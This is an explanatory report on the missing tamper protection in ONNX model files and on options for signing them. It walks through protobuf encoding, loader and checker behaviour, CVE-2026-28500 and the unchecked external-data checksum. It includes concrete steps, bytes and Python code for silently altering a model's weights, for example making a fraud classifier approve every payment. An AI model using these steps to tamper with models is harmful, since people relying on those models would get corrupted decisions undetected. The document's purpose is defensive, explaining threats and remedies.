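# Integrity and authenticity of ONNX model files: missing tamper protection and options for signing

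## What is in an ONNX file, and what would protect it?

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open file format for trained machine-learning models. A trained model consists of a computation, such as a chain of matrix multiplications, and the numbers learned in training, called weights. Developers train models in one program, often PyTorch or TensorFlow, and then want to run them elsewhere, such as on a server with different software, a phone, or a chip with its own compiler. According to ONNX's *About*, the format aims to free developers from lock-in to one such ecosystem. The training program exports the model to an ONNX file, and another program loads the file and runs the model. ONNX Runtime, a widely used loader, is developed separately from the format.

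Microsoft and others founded the project in 2017. It now belongs to LF AI & Data, a foundation under the Linux Foundation, where several vendors govern it jointly. The Linux Foundation's *ONNX* entry lists 8,039 contributors from 998 organisations.

An ONNX file may pass through a build server, a public model repository, a mirror, a company's own storage and the disk of the device that runs it between training and use. Anyone who can write to the file at one of those places can change the model. The format defines no signature and no verified record of origin, so a recipient who has only the file cannot tell whether it is the one the publisher made. How much this matters depends on how easy the file is to change, which depends on its contents.

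### The model and its metadata

An ONNX file is a single message in Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, a binary encoding for structured data. The outermost message has the type ModelProto. The specification that ONNX publishes explains what the fields mean, and a schema file called onnx.proto, in which ONNX assigns every field a type and a number, fixes the syntax. As of version 13 of the format, from November 2025, ModelProto has twelve fields:

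| Field | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ir_version | 1 | version of the format ("intermediate representation", or IR) |
| producer_name | 2 | tool that generated the file |
| producer_version | 3 | version of that tool |
| domain | 4 | namespace of the model, such as org.onnx |
| model_version | 5 | version of the model itself, an integer |
| doc_string | 6 | documentation for human readers |
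| graph | 7 | the computation and its weights |
| opset_import | 8 | sets of operators that the model uses |
| metadata_props | 14 | free pairs of key and text |
| training_info | 20 | optional instructions for training |
| functions | 25 | operators defined inside the file |
| configuration | 26 | optional layouts for running on several devices |

Some of these fields let a program check whether it can run the model before it computes anything. The ir_version field gives the version of the file format. Version 10 dates from March 2024, and ONNX's *API Reference* for release 1.23.0 of the onnx software gives version 14. The opset_import entries specify which version of each operator's definition applies; operators are the model's building blocks, such as matrix multiplication. The standard operator set grows with the releases. Fehlner (2026) announced set 26 in April 2026 in *ONNX v1.21.0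 Released*, and ONNX Runtime's *Integrate ONNX 1.22.0 (opset 27)* later raised the highest set the loader accepts to 27.

Other fields state a model's origin without proving it. The specification requires a domain based on the identity of the responsible organisation, written in reverse like a Java package name. According to the comments in onnx.proto, the domain, the model version and the graph's name together form the graph's "unique identity". This naming convention works among honest publishers, but the domain is not evidence of origin, because whoever writes the file chooses it and nothing in the format ties it to control of the corresponding internet address. For example, anyone can put com.microsoft.cognitiveservices, one of the schema's own examples, in field 4. The author's name is also unverified, since the standard metadata key for it, model_author, holds a comma-separated list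 of names in plain text.

None of the twelve fields holds a cryptographic signature, a public key or a digest of the model. (The specification uses the word "signature" for the list of an operator's inputs, outputs and attributes.) The schema's only checksum is optional and covers only weights stored in a separate file.

### The graph

Field 7, the graph, contains everything that the loader executes. Its four main lists are the inputs, outputs, initializers and nodes. The inputs and outputs are the values that enter and leave the model, each with a name, a type and a shape. The initializers are named arrays of constants, usually trained weights. The nodes are the operations. Each node lists the name of an operator and the names of the values it takes and produces. Only these names connect the nodes, so a node that produces Y1 feeds every later node that lists Y1 among its inputs. The specification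 requires each node to come after the nodes that produce the values it uses. It also forbids cycles and doesn't allow two nodes in a graph to produce values with the same name.

mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* contains a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input X has three numbers per row and its output Out has two. Four initializers, W1, B1, W2 and B2, hold 26 weights between them. There are four nodes:

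- Y1 = X·W1 + B1 (operator Gemm, a matrix multiplication with an added term)
- Y2 = max(0, Y1) (operator Relu)
- Z = Y2·W2 + B2 (Gemm again)
- Out = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z)) (operator Sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1)

With the weights in that example, the input (1, 1, 1) gives Z = (0.1237, 0.1416) and an output of about (0.531, 0.535). Suppose someone changes the first number in B2 from 0.01 to 5 and leaves the operators, names and shapes as they were. The first component of Z becomes 5.1137 and the first output rises to 0.994. Because Relu never produces a negative number and the weights in W2 are all positive, the first component of Z can no longer fall below 5, so the first output stays above 0.993 for any input. If a bank reads that output as the probability that a payment is legitimate, every payment now passes.

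Such a change can sit in a node's attributes as well as in initializers. Attributes are constants stored in the node, and the specification mentions coefficients from training as a common use for them. An attribute can also be a whole graph. The If operator, for example, has one attribute with the graph to run when a condition holds and another with the graph to run when it does not.

The functions in field 25 are a further place. A function defines a new operator in terms of existing ones, and mmapped.blog shows one called Double, whose body adds the input to itself. Replace Add with Mul in that body, and every node that calls Double squares its input instead, although no node in the main graph has changed. (The specification lets a loader substitute its own implementation of a function, in which case the edited body has no effect.)

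mmapped.blog describes ONNX as secure because, unlike models distributed as Python code, an ONNX file does not allow arbitrary code execution. That is a real advantage. The file refers to standard operators by name, and the loader supplies the code for them. But the argument concerns what a model can do to the computer, and the bank in the example loses money without a line of foreign code having run.

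### From fields to bytes

A protobuf message is a plain series of records, one after another. Each record opens with a tag, which packs two things into one number: the field number from the schema and a wire type, which determines where the value ends. The formula in Protocol Buffers' *Encoding* amounts to

tag = field number × 8 + wire type

Wire type 0 is a variable-length integer, in which seven bits of each byte hold part of the value and the eighth shows whether another byte follows. Wire type 2, used for text, raw bytes and nested messages, is a length followed by that many bytes. A program needs only the wire type to find where a record ends, so it can skip fields that its version of the schema lacks.

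Take the seven bytes 08 0A 12 03 61 62 63, written in hexadecimal as usual:

| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 08 | 8 = 1 × 8 + 0, so field 1, wire type 0 |
| 0A | the integer 10 |
| 12 | 18 = 2 × 8 + 2, so field 2, wire type 2 |
| 03 | three bytes follow |
| 61 62 63 | the letters a, b, c |

In onnx.proto, field 1 of ModelProto is ir_version and field 2 is producer_name, so the bytes encode format version 10 and a producer called "abc". The file doesn't contain the field names, so a reader needs the public schema to recover them. These seven bytes parse as the start of a model, but they aren't usable as one because they contain no graph. Changing 61 to 78 changes the producer to "xbc". The altered message is still well-formed because no other byte depends on that letter.

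A whole model follows the same rules. The graph starts with the tag 3A (58, or 7 × 8 + 2), followed by its length and its own nested records. Field 25, functions, has the tag 202, which does not fit in seven bits and so takes two bytes, CA 01. Protobuf limits a message to less than 2 GiB, so large models keep their weights in separate files. It also does not fix the order of the records, so one model can have several valid byte sequences.

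The weights are as readable as the producer's name. An initializer is a message of type TensorProto, with a name, a shape, a data type and the values. A common home for the values is raw_data, field 9, which the schema defines as fixed-width numbers with the lowest byte first, and with fractions in IEEE 754, the ordinary floating-point standard. Stored this way, the two numbers of B2 (0.01 and 0.02) give the following record:

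4A 08 0A D7 23 3C 0A D7 A3 3C

The tag 4A is 74 in decimal, or 9 × 8 + 2. The 08 means that eight bytes follow; the first four encode 0.01 and the last four encode 0.02. To change 0.01 to 5, an attacker overwrites 0A D7 23 3C with 00 00 A0 40. The file size doesn't change, and every length recorded in the file stays correct.

Nobody needs to edit hexadecimal by hand, though. The protoc tool that comes with protobuf turns an ONNX file into readable text, and a free viewer called Netron draws the graph. The onnx library for Python loads the whole model into ordinary objects, lets a program assign to any part and writes the result back:

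```python
import onnx
from onnx import numpy_helper

model = onnx.load("model.onnx")
for tensor in model.graph.initializer:
    if tensor.name == "B2":
        values = numpy_helper.to_array(tensor).copy()
        values[0] = 5.0
        tensor.CopyFrom(numpy_helper.from_array(values, "B2"))
onnx.save(model, "model.onnx")
```

A few more lines of code would replace a node, add a function or fill in a different author. Tools that convert old models to new operator sets, shrink weights to fewer bits or merge operations for speed all work by rewriting the file, so allowing such edits is not a flaw in the library. An exchange format that resisted rewriting would be of little use. But ONNX has no way for the next person to tell that a file has been rewritten, or who did it.

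### What protection can mean

"Protecting" a model file can mean several things, and a tool that delivers one of them often delivers none of the others.

Data has integrity if it has not changed since some reference moment. The choice of moment matters because a file can be unchanged since its upload and still differ from what the publisher trained, if someone altered it before the upload.

Authenticity means that data comes from the party named as its source. An exact copy of a model posted anonymously on a forum has integrity, because it has not changed since the original post, but it has no named source to hold responsible.

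Provenance is the record of where a model came from and which steps produced it, including the training data, the code, any earlier model it was fine-tuned from, and the tool that exported the ONNX file. A company can sign a model that it downloaded from elsewhere, so a valid signature shows the recipient who vouches for the file but not how the model was produced.

Confidentiality means that only chosen people can read the data. An ordinary ONNX file doesn't provide it. Encryption can, but some forms of encryption don't protect integrity, although people sometimes expect them to. In counter mode, a common way of using a cipher, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. Since one bit of every floating-point weight is its sign, an attacker who knows where a weight is stored can reverse its sign without being able to read it. A publisher who gives a model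 away doesn't need confidentiality, but the people who use the model still want integrity, so that they get the right weights.

### Digests, authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 32-byte digest. Changing one bit of a file gives a completely different digest, and no published method finds two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. Anyone can compute a digest because the function uses no key. A matching digest proves that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier, but only to someone who has reason to trust the earlier digest.

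Suppose a website offers model.onnx and, in the same folder, a text file with its SHA-256 digest. If the download breaks off or a disk corrupts a block, the digest that the user computes will not match the one in the text file, and the user downloads the model again. But an attacker with write access to the folder can replace the model and overwrite the text file with the replacement's digest, so the user's check still passes. Moving the digest into metadata_props inside the ONNX file would not help, since the attacker can rewrite that field along with the weights. A digest is useful against an attacker when it reaches the user by a route the attacker does not control, such as a configuration file that the user's own team wrote when it first tested the model.

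A keyed authentication code closes this gap with a secret key. The sender computes a tag from the file and the key, then sends the tag with the file. The most common construction, HMAC, does this with an ordinary hash function. An attacker who lacks the key can replace the file but cannot compute a matching tag. However, the recipient needs the same key to check the tag, and anyone who can check tags can also make them. A valid tag therefore shows a key holder only that some key holder produced it, and it proves nothing to an outsider such as a court or a customer. This is fine for a company that wants to check its own models on its own servers. It is unsuitable for a publisher with ten thousand downloaders, because each of them would need the key and could then forge models for all the others.

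Digital signatures split the key in two. The publisher signs with a private key that never leaves its hands, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, which is useless for signing:

- signature = Sign(private key, file)
- Verify(public key, file, signature) = accept or reject

The signing step usually works on a digest of the file, so the size of the model hardly matters. A valid signature proves to anyone with the right public key that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. Because the recipient cannot have forged the signature, they can show it to others as evidence.

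A signature protects the model only if the user checks it with the right public key. If the user takes the key from the same folder as the model, an attacker can make a new key pair and replace the model, the signature and the public key together. The user therefore still has to get the key by another, trusted route, but the key is short and stays the same from one model to the next.

The onnx software package shows how a digest and a signature work together. Its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, is titled *Open Neural Network Exchange* and lists a SHA-256 digest for the source archive of release 1.20.1, along with an attestation, which is a signed statement about the file. The attestation contains the digest and identifies the automated release process, in the project's own repository, that published the archive. An attacker who replaced both the archive and the displayed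 digest would still have to produce a matching attestation. An ONNX model has a similarly checkable origin only if its publisher adds a way to verify it from outside the format.

### Where the attacker stands

Whether any of this helps depends on what the attacker can reach. The threat model in the ONNX security assurance case (ONNX, 2026) considers a malicious file that attacks the software parsing it, a compromise of the onnx package on its way to users, and a model that refers to weight files outside its own folder. These are threats to the onnx software and the computer it runs on. The threat model does not include a well-formed model in which an attacker has changed the number in B2. An attacker could make that change from three positions: the publisher or its build system, the distribution channel, and the machine that runs the model.

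An attacker at the publisher or inside its build system could change the model before the publisher signs it. The attacker could be an employee or someone with an employee's stolen password. A conversion tool could also add something during export. In each case, the publisher's signature covers the altered model and verifies as valid. Only other evidence may reveal the change to a recipient, such as a trustworthy record of how the publisher built the model or tests of how it behaves.

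The distribution channel is everything between signing and checking, including the model repository, its mirrors, caches, the network, and shared office drives. An attacker in this channel can replace the model and everything stored beside it but does not have the publisher's private key. Signatures are best suited to stopping this kind of attacker. A user who already has the right public key and refuses files that fail the check will reject an altered model, even if the attacker controls every server along the way.

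An attacker with administrator rights on the machine that runs the model can bypass the signature check. They can swap the file after it passes the check, add a different public key to the list of trusted ones, patch the loader to accept every file, or change the weights in memory without touching the file. ONNX's security case excludes the compromise of a user's own machine, as do most software projects, because a program cannot reliably verify itself on a computer that someone else controls. Someone who must rely on such a machine remotely, as a hospital does with a rented server, needs evidence from a part of it that the attacker cannot rewrite, which in practice means hardware.

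## What do ONNX tools check when they fetch and load a model?

Python programs usually open an ONNX model with `onnx.load("model.onnx")`. The call succeeds if the file is a well-formed protobuf message and the loader can read any separate weight files. It does not test whether the graph follows the format's rules; a separate function, the checker, does that. Neither function checks who made the file. Both accept the altered bank model, which has 5 in place of 0.01 in B2, without a warning.

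### Nothing in the file to test against

To test a file's origin, a loader needs something to compare the file with, and the format does not supply it. The fields that name a source are plain strings, and three lines of Python fill them in:

```python
model.producer_name = "pytorch"
model.domain = "com.microsoft.cognitiveservices"
onnx.helper.set_model_props(model, {"model_author": "Microsoft"})
```

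The ONNX specification defines two standard keys for metadata_props, model_author and model_license, and neither holds a digest or a signature. Since version 10 of the format, graphs, functions and nodes have also had metadata lists. This metadata could hold a signature, but there is no agreed key under which a loader could look for one. The release notes for ONNX 1.21.0 include a change to the model's domain from MUST to SHOULD, so a model no longer has to name an organisation.

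### Loading, step by step

The source code that ONNX publishes for onnx.load is short. The function:

1. reads the whole file into memory
2. picks a decoder from the file's extension (protobuf, unless the extension points to a text or JSON version of the format)
3. decodes the bytes into a ModelProto
4. reads weights from separate files if the model refers to any, provided that it knows the model's folder and the caller has not switched this step off
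5. returns the model

Decoding catches damage to the structure of the file. In the earlier example, 08 0A 12 03 61 62 63, the byte 03 gives the length of the producer's name. If 03 becomes 7F, the stated length is 127 bytes, but only three bytes remain, so the parser stops with an error. A download that breaks off halfway usually fails too, because the graph's stated length runs past the end of the file. Decoding does not detect changed letters in the name or changed bytes in a weight.

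The parser also accepts fields for which it has no definition. For example, if someone appends the five bytes A2 06 02 68 69 to a model, they add a field containing the text "hi". The first two bytes encode the tag 802, or 100 × 8 + 2, which means field 100, and ModelProto has no such field. According to the security assurance case from ONNX, the parser "accepts and preserves unknown fields for forward compatibility". A program that opens this model and saves it again therefore writes the "hi" back. This lets an old tool handle a file from a newer one without destroying data it cannot interpret, but it also means that the parser does not reject a file because someone has planted an unknown field in it.

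For separate weight files, ONNX's code restricts the paths to the model's folder and checks the stated data positions against the file's size, but it never checks the data against the optional checksum.

### What the checker adds

Testing the graph takes a second call:

```python
onnx.checker.check_model("model.onnx", full_check=True)
```

check_model raises an exception if it finds a problem and otherwise returns nothing. According to ONNX's documentation, it rejects a model if the format version is missing or newer than the checker supports, if metadata_props contains duplicate keys, or if a model from format version 3 onwards has no opset_import. It also checks the graph and rejects, for example, a model in which a node uses a value before another node has produced it.

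By default, the checker examines only operators from the standard sets. It applies the same checks to operators from private sets, such as those a chip maker defines for its own hardware, only if the caller adds check_custom_domain=True. The option full_check=True adds shape inference, which calculates the dimensions of each value from those of the inputs and weights. For example, if W2 in the bank's network had three columns, the output would have three numbers per row, and shape inference would report a conflict with the two that the file declares.

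None of these checks detects the change to B2, which is still an array of two 32-bit numbers under the right name. Replacing Add with Mul in a function also passes, since both operators take two inputs and give one output. The checker is public software, so an attacker can run it on the altered model before releasing it and fix whatever it reports.

| Stage | When it runs | What it rejects | What it accepts |
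|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | in every onnx.load | broken record structure, most truncated files | changed values of the same size, unknown fields |
| External weights | in onnx.load, if the model has any | paths outside the folder, positions beyond the end of a file | changed bytes inside the weight file |
| Checker | only on request | graphs that break the rules it tests | changed weights, well-formed changes to the graph |
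| Shape inference | only on request | contradictory dimensions | any change that leaves the dimensions consistent |

The checker also misses some models that do break the rules. A bug report on Hugging Face, a site that hosts public models, describes a May 2026 test of release 1.21.0 with an array that declared a million 32-bit numbers. The array should have held 4,000,000 bytes but held only four, and check_model passed it. This was one person's test, but ONNX's release notes for 1.22.0 also suggest that the checker had missed size errors, since they list a new size check for arrays whose elements take less than a byte each.

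Other malformed models could pass the checker and then crash shape inference. Debian's package tracker lists three such flaws, all fixed in version 1.22.0. One involves the ConvTranspose operator, whose weights should have at least three dimensions. If the weights had fewer and the model didn't specify a kernel size, shape inference read from an empty list and could crash. Because full_check=True also runs shape inference, this stricter check was probably exposed to the same crash in older versions.

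A program that runs the model, such as ONNX Runtime, has its own loading code and does its own checks. The specification requires it to support every operator set the model imports or reject the model. This check shows that the program can run the file, but it would not catch the bank's altered model, which runs as well as the original.

### What ONNX promises about malicious files

ONNX states these limits openly. Its security assurance case, version 1.2 of August 2026, sets out which attacks the project defends against and how. The project wrote it to support its application for a badge from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which awards such badges to projects that follow good security practice. The document covers the onnx code and the Python package, and so leaves out ONNX Runtime and other loaders. For each of its three threats, it sets a boundary:

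| Threat | What ONNX covers | What ONNX leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | memory safety in parsing, checking, shape inference and version conversion | files that exhaust memory or time; running untrusted models in the reference runtime |
| Compromised onnx package | integrity of the published packages and the libraries compiled into them | the user's own machine or build server; flaws in the original code of indirect dependencies |
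| References to external weights | paths that lead outside the model's folder | files that the user has explicitly made available to that folder |

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the memory that belongs to it. If a program isn't memory-safe, a crafted file can crash it or take control of it. The altered bank model does neither, and the ONNX project doesn't promise to detect the alteration.

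The assurance case grades the software against seven classic principles of secure design and gives it only "partial" marks on two of them, fail-safe defaults (a system should be in its safe state unless someone chooses otherwise) and complete mediation (every access should be checked). Both marks are partial because onnx.load does not call the checker. ONNX describes the checker's validation as "best-effort" and warns that a model that passes may still contain nodes that break the specification.

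A checker that has only the file cannot determine that B2 should start with 0.01, and retraining legitimately changes thousands of weights, so it would be unfair to call this negligence. Calling the checker automatically would catch more broken files, but not the altered bank model. The danger is that a user takes "the model is valid" to mean that it is the right model.

### Signed software, unsigned models

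The onnx package has much better protection than the models it opens because it has attestations on PyPI. According to ONNX's verification guide, the project creates them through Sigstore, a public signing service. Users check them with a small tool, giving it the name of the package file and the repository that should have produced it. A successful check confirms the file's integrity and origin, and that the signature is in a public log.

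Release 1.22.0 added provenance attestations at Build Level 2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scale for how well a project protects and documents its builds. At this level, a hosted build service produces and signs the build record, so a developer can't simply write one by hand. The release also added an inventory of the package's components to the package. The PyPI page for ONNX's weekly previews now displays an SLSA 2 badge.

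The signature on the onnx package covers only the package's own bytes, not users' models. The bank can therefore verify that its copy of onnx is genuine and still use it to open the altered model.

### The ONNX Hub and CVE-2026-28500

For some years the onnx package did compare downloaded models with a digest. It included a client for the ONNX Hub, a way to fetch ready-made models by name. As the documentation from ONNX explains, the server side was a GitHub repository with a file called ONNX_HUB_MANIFEST.json, which listed the models and their metadata. The client's source code from ONNX shows what happened when someone called onnx.hub.load("resnet50"):

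1. The client downloaded the manifest from the chosen repository, by default the main branch of onnx/models.
2. It found the entries under that name and took the one for the newest operator set.
3. It looked for a copy of the model in a local cache.
4. If there was no copy and the repository was not the default one, it printed a warning and asked the user whether to continue.
5. It downloaded the model.
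6. It computed the SHA-256 digest of the model and compared it with the one in the manifest, if the manifest gave one.
7. It passed the bytes to onnx.load.

The caller could turn off the question in step 4 by passing silent=True. In March 2026 GitHub published an advisory that treats this as a security flaw, CVE-2026-28500. *GHSA-HQMJ-H5C6-369M* (2026), GCVE's copy of the advisory, describes a program that calls hub.load with silent=True and the name of an outside repository. The program then loads whatever the repository's owner provides, without showing anyone a warning.

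The parameter suppressed the warning, as its documentation said it would, and the caller also had to choose the outside repository. The second half of the advisory describes a more serious problem. The code ONNX shipped took the digest in step 6 from a manifest in the same repository as the model, so an attacker who controlled the repository could write both. The advisory calls the check "useless" for that reason. Keeping a digest in the same folder as the file has the same weakness.

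Even a careful answer to the question in step 4 would not have fixed the digest check. Users were not asked about the default repository, so an attacker with write access to onnx/models could have replaced both a model and its digest without triggering a warning. Step 6 did catch broken downloads, damaged files in the cache, and old copies of models that had since changed. Users saw an error message that the model in the hub "may have been updated", which suggests that the developers were thinking more about outdated copies than about attackers.

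The trust rule accepted only the main branch, whose contents can change every day. The client treated any commit of onnx/models as untrusted, even though a commit identifier refers to one fixed state of a repository. After ONNX reorganised its model collection, GitHub user rchevalier-brainchip reported in *Resnet50 is no longer 'available' through the hub.load()* that the ordinary call failed because the file had gone, but that the call worked with a commit from before the reorganisation. Loading the model from that commit triggered the warning.

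Assessments of the harm differ. GitHub rates the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as none, which is odd for a flaw that lets a stranger's model load unnoticed. The rating is probably based on the scenario described in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, in which an attacker combines the flaw with others in file handling to steal passwords and keys. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-103* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates both losses as high and the flaw as critical, at 9.1 out of 10. GitHub did file the flaw under "insufficient verification of data authenticity", among other categories of weakness. None of these categories is on the list of weaknesses that ONNX's assurance case addresses.

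### Is there a fix, and does the hub still exist?

A user who looks up the flaw may wrongly conclude that no fix exists. NVD's description ends with a sentence saying that no patched versions were known "as of time of publication", and OSV's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) still had that sentence in August 2026. The PYSEC entry has the same sentence in its text, but its data lists 1.21.0rc1, a test version of 1.21.0, as the first fixed version. According to NVD's change history, GitHub submitted the sentence with the original record on March 17, 2026. The databases kept displaying it after it was out of date.

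The advisory lists 1.21.0rc1 as the fixed version, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) lists the finished release, 1.21.0. They differ only because the advisory includes test versions. Anyone with 1.21.0 or later has the fix.

ONNX fixed the problem by removing the hub, and the advisory's solution section says only "Resolved by removing the feature". ONNX did not introduce a signed manifest or get the digests from a safer source. The release notes for 1.21.0 do not mention the hub by name and list no breaking changes. They include only a merge of unspecified security fixes, which is little help to anyone who depended on the hub.

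The hub had already fallen behind by then. In the GitHub discussion *Add "new" models to ONNX Model Hub tool*, a user pointed out that the tool worked only with older models, and a reply confirmed that nobody had added the new ones. So the hub is no longer a supported way to get models. But old copies of the client remain in use. In November 2026, when the newest release of onnx was 1.23.2, Debian's stable version still shipped 1.17.0, and the tracker listed CVE-2026-28500 as unresolved in Debian.

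Former hub users must now download model files by other means and load them with onnx.load, which doesn't check them against any digest. The hub's checks were useful for detecting damaged downloads but gave false assurance against attackers. Users can guard against both in a few lines of code by comparing the file's SHA-256 digest with a trusted one in the project's own configuration.

### Why the format has no signature

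Neither ONNX's specification nor the release notes for 1.21.0 and 1.22.0 explain why signatures were left out. The clearest record of its designers' concerns is an early proposal, still distributed with ONNX's source code, for a different file format. It would store a model as a zip archive, with the ModelProto in one entry and each large array of weights in a separate entry. The stated aims were to get around protobuf's size limit and make loading faster.

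The design required each array to start at a multiple of 64 bytes, so that a program could map the archive into memory and use the weights without copying them. It put the ModelProto at the end of the archive, so that a tool could edit the graph without repacking the weights. Its designers considered such edits "the common case". They did not discuss signatures, tampering or the identity of the publisher. Zip archives include a simple checksum for each entry to detect accidental damage, but an attacker can recompute it. The specification now puts large weights in ordinary separate files instead.

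The rest of this explanation is inference. ONNX's designers wanted many programs to exchange and rewrite models, and each rewrite by a converter or optimiser would have invalidated a signature in the file. The specification also doesn't prescribe how to run a model, and it allows for code generators and hardware as well as ordinary software. Requiring all of them to verify signatures would have forced each to manage keys. It is also possible that nobody thought of signature checks in 2017. The documents don't discuss them, so we can't tell whether the omission was a decision or an oversight.

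There are good reasons to keep signatures out of the ONNX format. A program can check a detached signature over the raw bytes before it gives them to the protobuf parser. To reach a signature inside the ModelProto, it would have to parse the file first, which would expose it to hostile files that attack the parser, a threat listed in ONNX's own assurance case. A signature inside the file also cannot cover the whole file, because inserting it changes the bytes. PDF solves this by leaving the signature's own bytes out of the calculation, and ONNX would need a similar rule.

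A model also often consists of several files. Large ONNX models store their weights separately, and a language model needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with. A signature in one file protects the others only if it also lists their digests. OpenSSF (2025) announced a common signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which treats a model as a set of files. OpenSSF says the accompanying software works with models of any format and size. A company that uses ONNX, PyTorch and other formats can therefore sign them all with one procedure, which would not be possible if each format had its own signature field.

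*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lets the model's user decide whom to trust. Users first decide whether they trust the identity behind a signed claim, and only then check the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, they can reduce their trust in that identity. A format cannot decide whom users should trust, because a hospital and a hobbyist may reasonably trust different publishers. Detached signatures let an auditor or the hospital itself add a signature later without altering the model or breaking the publisher's signature.

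The main argument for embedding the signature in model.onnx is convenience, because a detached signature is easy to leave behind when someone copies the model to another folder. A standard field would also give every loader the same place to look. But an attacker can delete an embedded signature as easily as change a weight, and older loaders would ignore the unknown field and run the model anyway. Whether embedded or detached, a signature protects only users whose software refuses unsigned models.

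## What happens when the weights are in a separate file?

The bank's network has only 26 weights and fits into one file. Many models exceed protobuf's 2 GiB limit, which is enough for about 537 million 32-bit weights. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, for example, needs 14 GB. For such a model, the ONNX file contains the graph and the name, type and shape of each array, and one or more other files contain the numbers, which ONNX calls external data.

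When the weights are in a separate file, a digest or signature over model.onnx covers the pointer to that file but not the weights, so the check passes no matter how much the weights change.

### How model.onnx points to the weights

The pointer consists of two fields in each array's TensorProto message. The field data_location has the value EXTERNAL if the numbers are in another file. The field external_data is a list of pairs of key and text, for which ONNX's *External Data* defines four keys:

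| Key | Required | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| location | yes | path of the weights file, relative to the folder of the ONNX file |
| offset | no | position of the array's first byte in that file |
| length | no | number of bytes in the array |
| checksum | no | SHA-1 digest of the whole weights file |

SHA-1 is an older hash function than SHA-256 and produces a 20-byte digest. After loading a model, software may also add a key called basepath, which holds the folder the model came from.

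Small models can use external data too. By default, ONNX's conversion function moves arrays of about 1,024 bytes or more, and the caller can lower the threshold. The bank could move all its weights like this:

```python
onnx.save_model(model, "model.onnx", save_as_external_data=True,
                location="weights.bin", size_threshold=0)
```

The new file, weights.bin, has no header and no names. It contains the four arrays one after another, 104 bytes in all:

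| Array | Shape | offset | length |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 3 × 4 | 0 | 48 |
| B1 | 4 | 48 | 16 |
| W2 | 4 × 2 | 64 | 32 |
| B2 | 2 | 96 | 8 |

To repeat the earlier attack, someone overwrites bytes 96 to 99 of weights.bin with 00 00 A0 40. B2 now starts with 5, and the network approves every payment. model.onnx hasn't changed, so its SHA-256 digest still matches and a signature over it is still valid.

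Signing only weights.bin would leave the pointers in the model file unprotected. If an attacker changes the text "96" in B2's pointer to "64", B2 takes its values from the first two numbers of W2. The weights file is intact, but the model computes something else. Protection therefore has to cover both files, or many more if the conversion function writes a separate file for each array.

A program can verify the signature on model.onnx and still load unverified weights. Suppose it reads the file into memory, verifies the signature there and passes the same bytes to ONNX Runtime, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and the load. ONNX Runtime can still read the external weights from disk. *Cleanup external data path validation*, a change to ONNX Runtime's loader, deals specifically with the weight paths of models loaded from memory.

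### The loader stores the checksum and ignores it

If model.onnx contained a checksum for weights.bin, comparing the two would expose the overwritten bytes. ONNX's own loader does not make the comparison. In the source code that ONNX published as of May 2026, loading an array takes five steps:

1. copy the recognised keys, including checksum, into a Python object
2. convert offset and length to integers and refuse negative values
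3. check the path in location and open the file
4. compare offset and length with the size of the file
5. read the bytes into the array

No later step uses the checksum from step 1. The module doesn't import a hash function, so it can't compute a digest to compare with the checksum. Once all the arrays are in memory, the loader deletes their external_data pairs, including the checksum.

The saving code also discards the checksum. A developer can pass one to set_external_data, the function that writes the pointer, but after writing the weights to disk, the saving code calls that function again with only the location, offset and length. This second call first deletes every existing key-value pair, including the checksum. A publisher who wants a checksum has to save the weights, reopen model.onnx without loading them and add the pair by hand. If someone later loads the complete model with onnx.load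 and saves it again, the checksum is lost again. Few ONNX files therefore probably contain a checksum, and a missing one is not a sign of tampering.

ONNX lists several changes to external data in the release notes for 1.22.0, but none that adds a comparison with the checksum. The newest release that ONNX had published by early December 2026 was 1.23.2, from October. Since a later version could behave differently from the May code, it is worth testing the installed one with a deliberately false checksum:

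```python
import onnx

model = onnx.load("model.onnx", load_external_data=False)
for tensor in model.graph.initializer:
    if tensor.data_location == onnx.TensorProto.EXTERNAL:
        tensor.external_data.add(key="checksum", value="0" * 40)
onnx.save(model, "test.onnx")
onnx.load("test.onnx")
```

The false checksum has 40 digits because a SHA-1 digest is 40 hexadecimal digits long. The script has to run in the folder that holds the weights. If the last line raises no error, the loader ignores the checksum, as the May 2026 code does. Opening test.onnx in ONNX Runtime tests whether that program ignores the checksum.

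The evidence on ONNX Runtime is less direct. *ConstExternalInitializerInfoImpl Struct Template Reference*, a page of its C++ documentation, lists functions that return an external array's file path, offset and size, but none that returns a checksum. A program therefore can't get the checksum through that interface, but the loader could still check it internally. An experiment with a wrong checksum suggests that it does not.

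### Two small demonstrations

Two undated pages on Hugging Face describe tests with tiny, purpose-built models. In *ONNX External Data*, the model has two weights, −1 and 1, stored in a file called weights.bin. The model gives a harmless input a score of −1 and a dangerous one a score of 1. The test replaces the weights with 1 and −1, which reverses both scores. If the file stores the weights as 32-bit numbers, the attack flips only two bits, the sign bit of each weight.

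The SHA-256 digest of model.onnx was the same before and after the change to the separate weights file. Both versions passed the checker and shape inference in onnx 1.16.0. ONNX Runtime 1.23.2 gave the reversed output in all ten runs in one process and all five runs in separate processes, without a warning or an error. The model contained no checksum, so neither program had anything to compare the weights with.

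*ONNX external_data checksum gap* adds a deliberately incorrect checksum. It uses onnx 1.21.0, so it must date from 2026. The model has a single weight, and model.onnx contains the digest of a file in which that weight is 1, but the file beside it holds 999. The checker passed the model with full_check=True, and ONNX Runtime 1.23.2 returned 999, again without a warning.

However, the test used a SHA-256 digest, which the page wrongly says the format requires. A SHA-256 digest has 64 hexadecimal digits instead of SHA-1's 40, so the test can't rule out that a program verifies proper SHA-1 values and skips anything else, although that would be an odd design. The source code rules this out for onnx. For ONNX Runtime, the result is good evidence about version 1.23.2 and weaker evidence about newer versions, which had reached 1.28.2 by September 2026.

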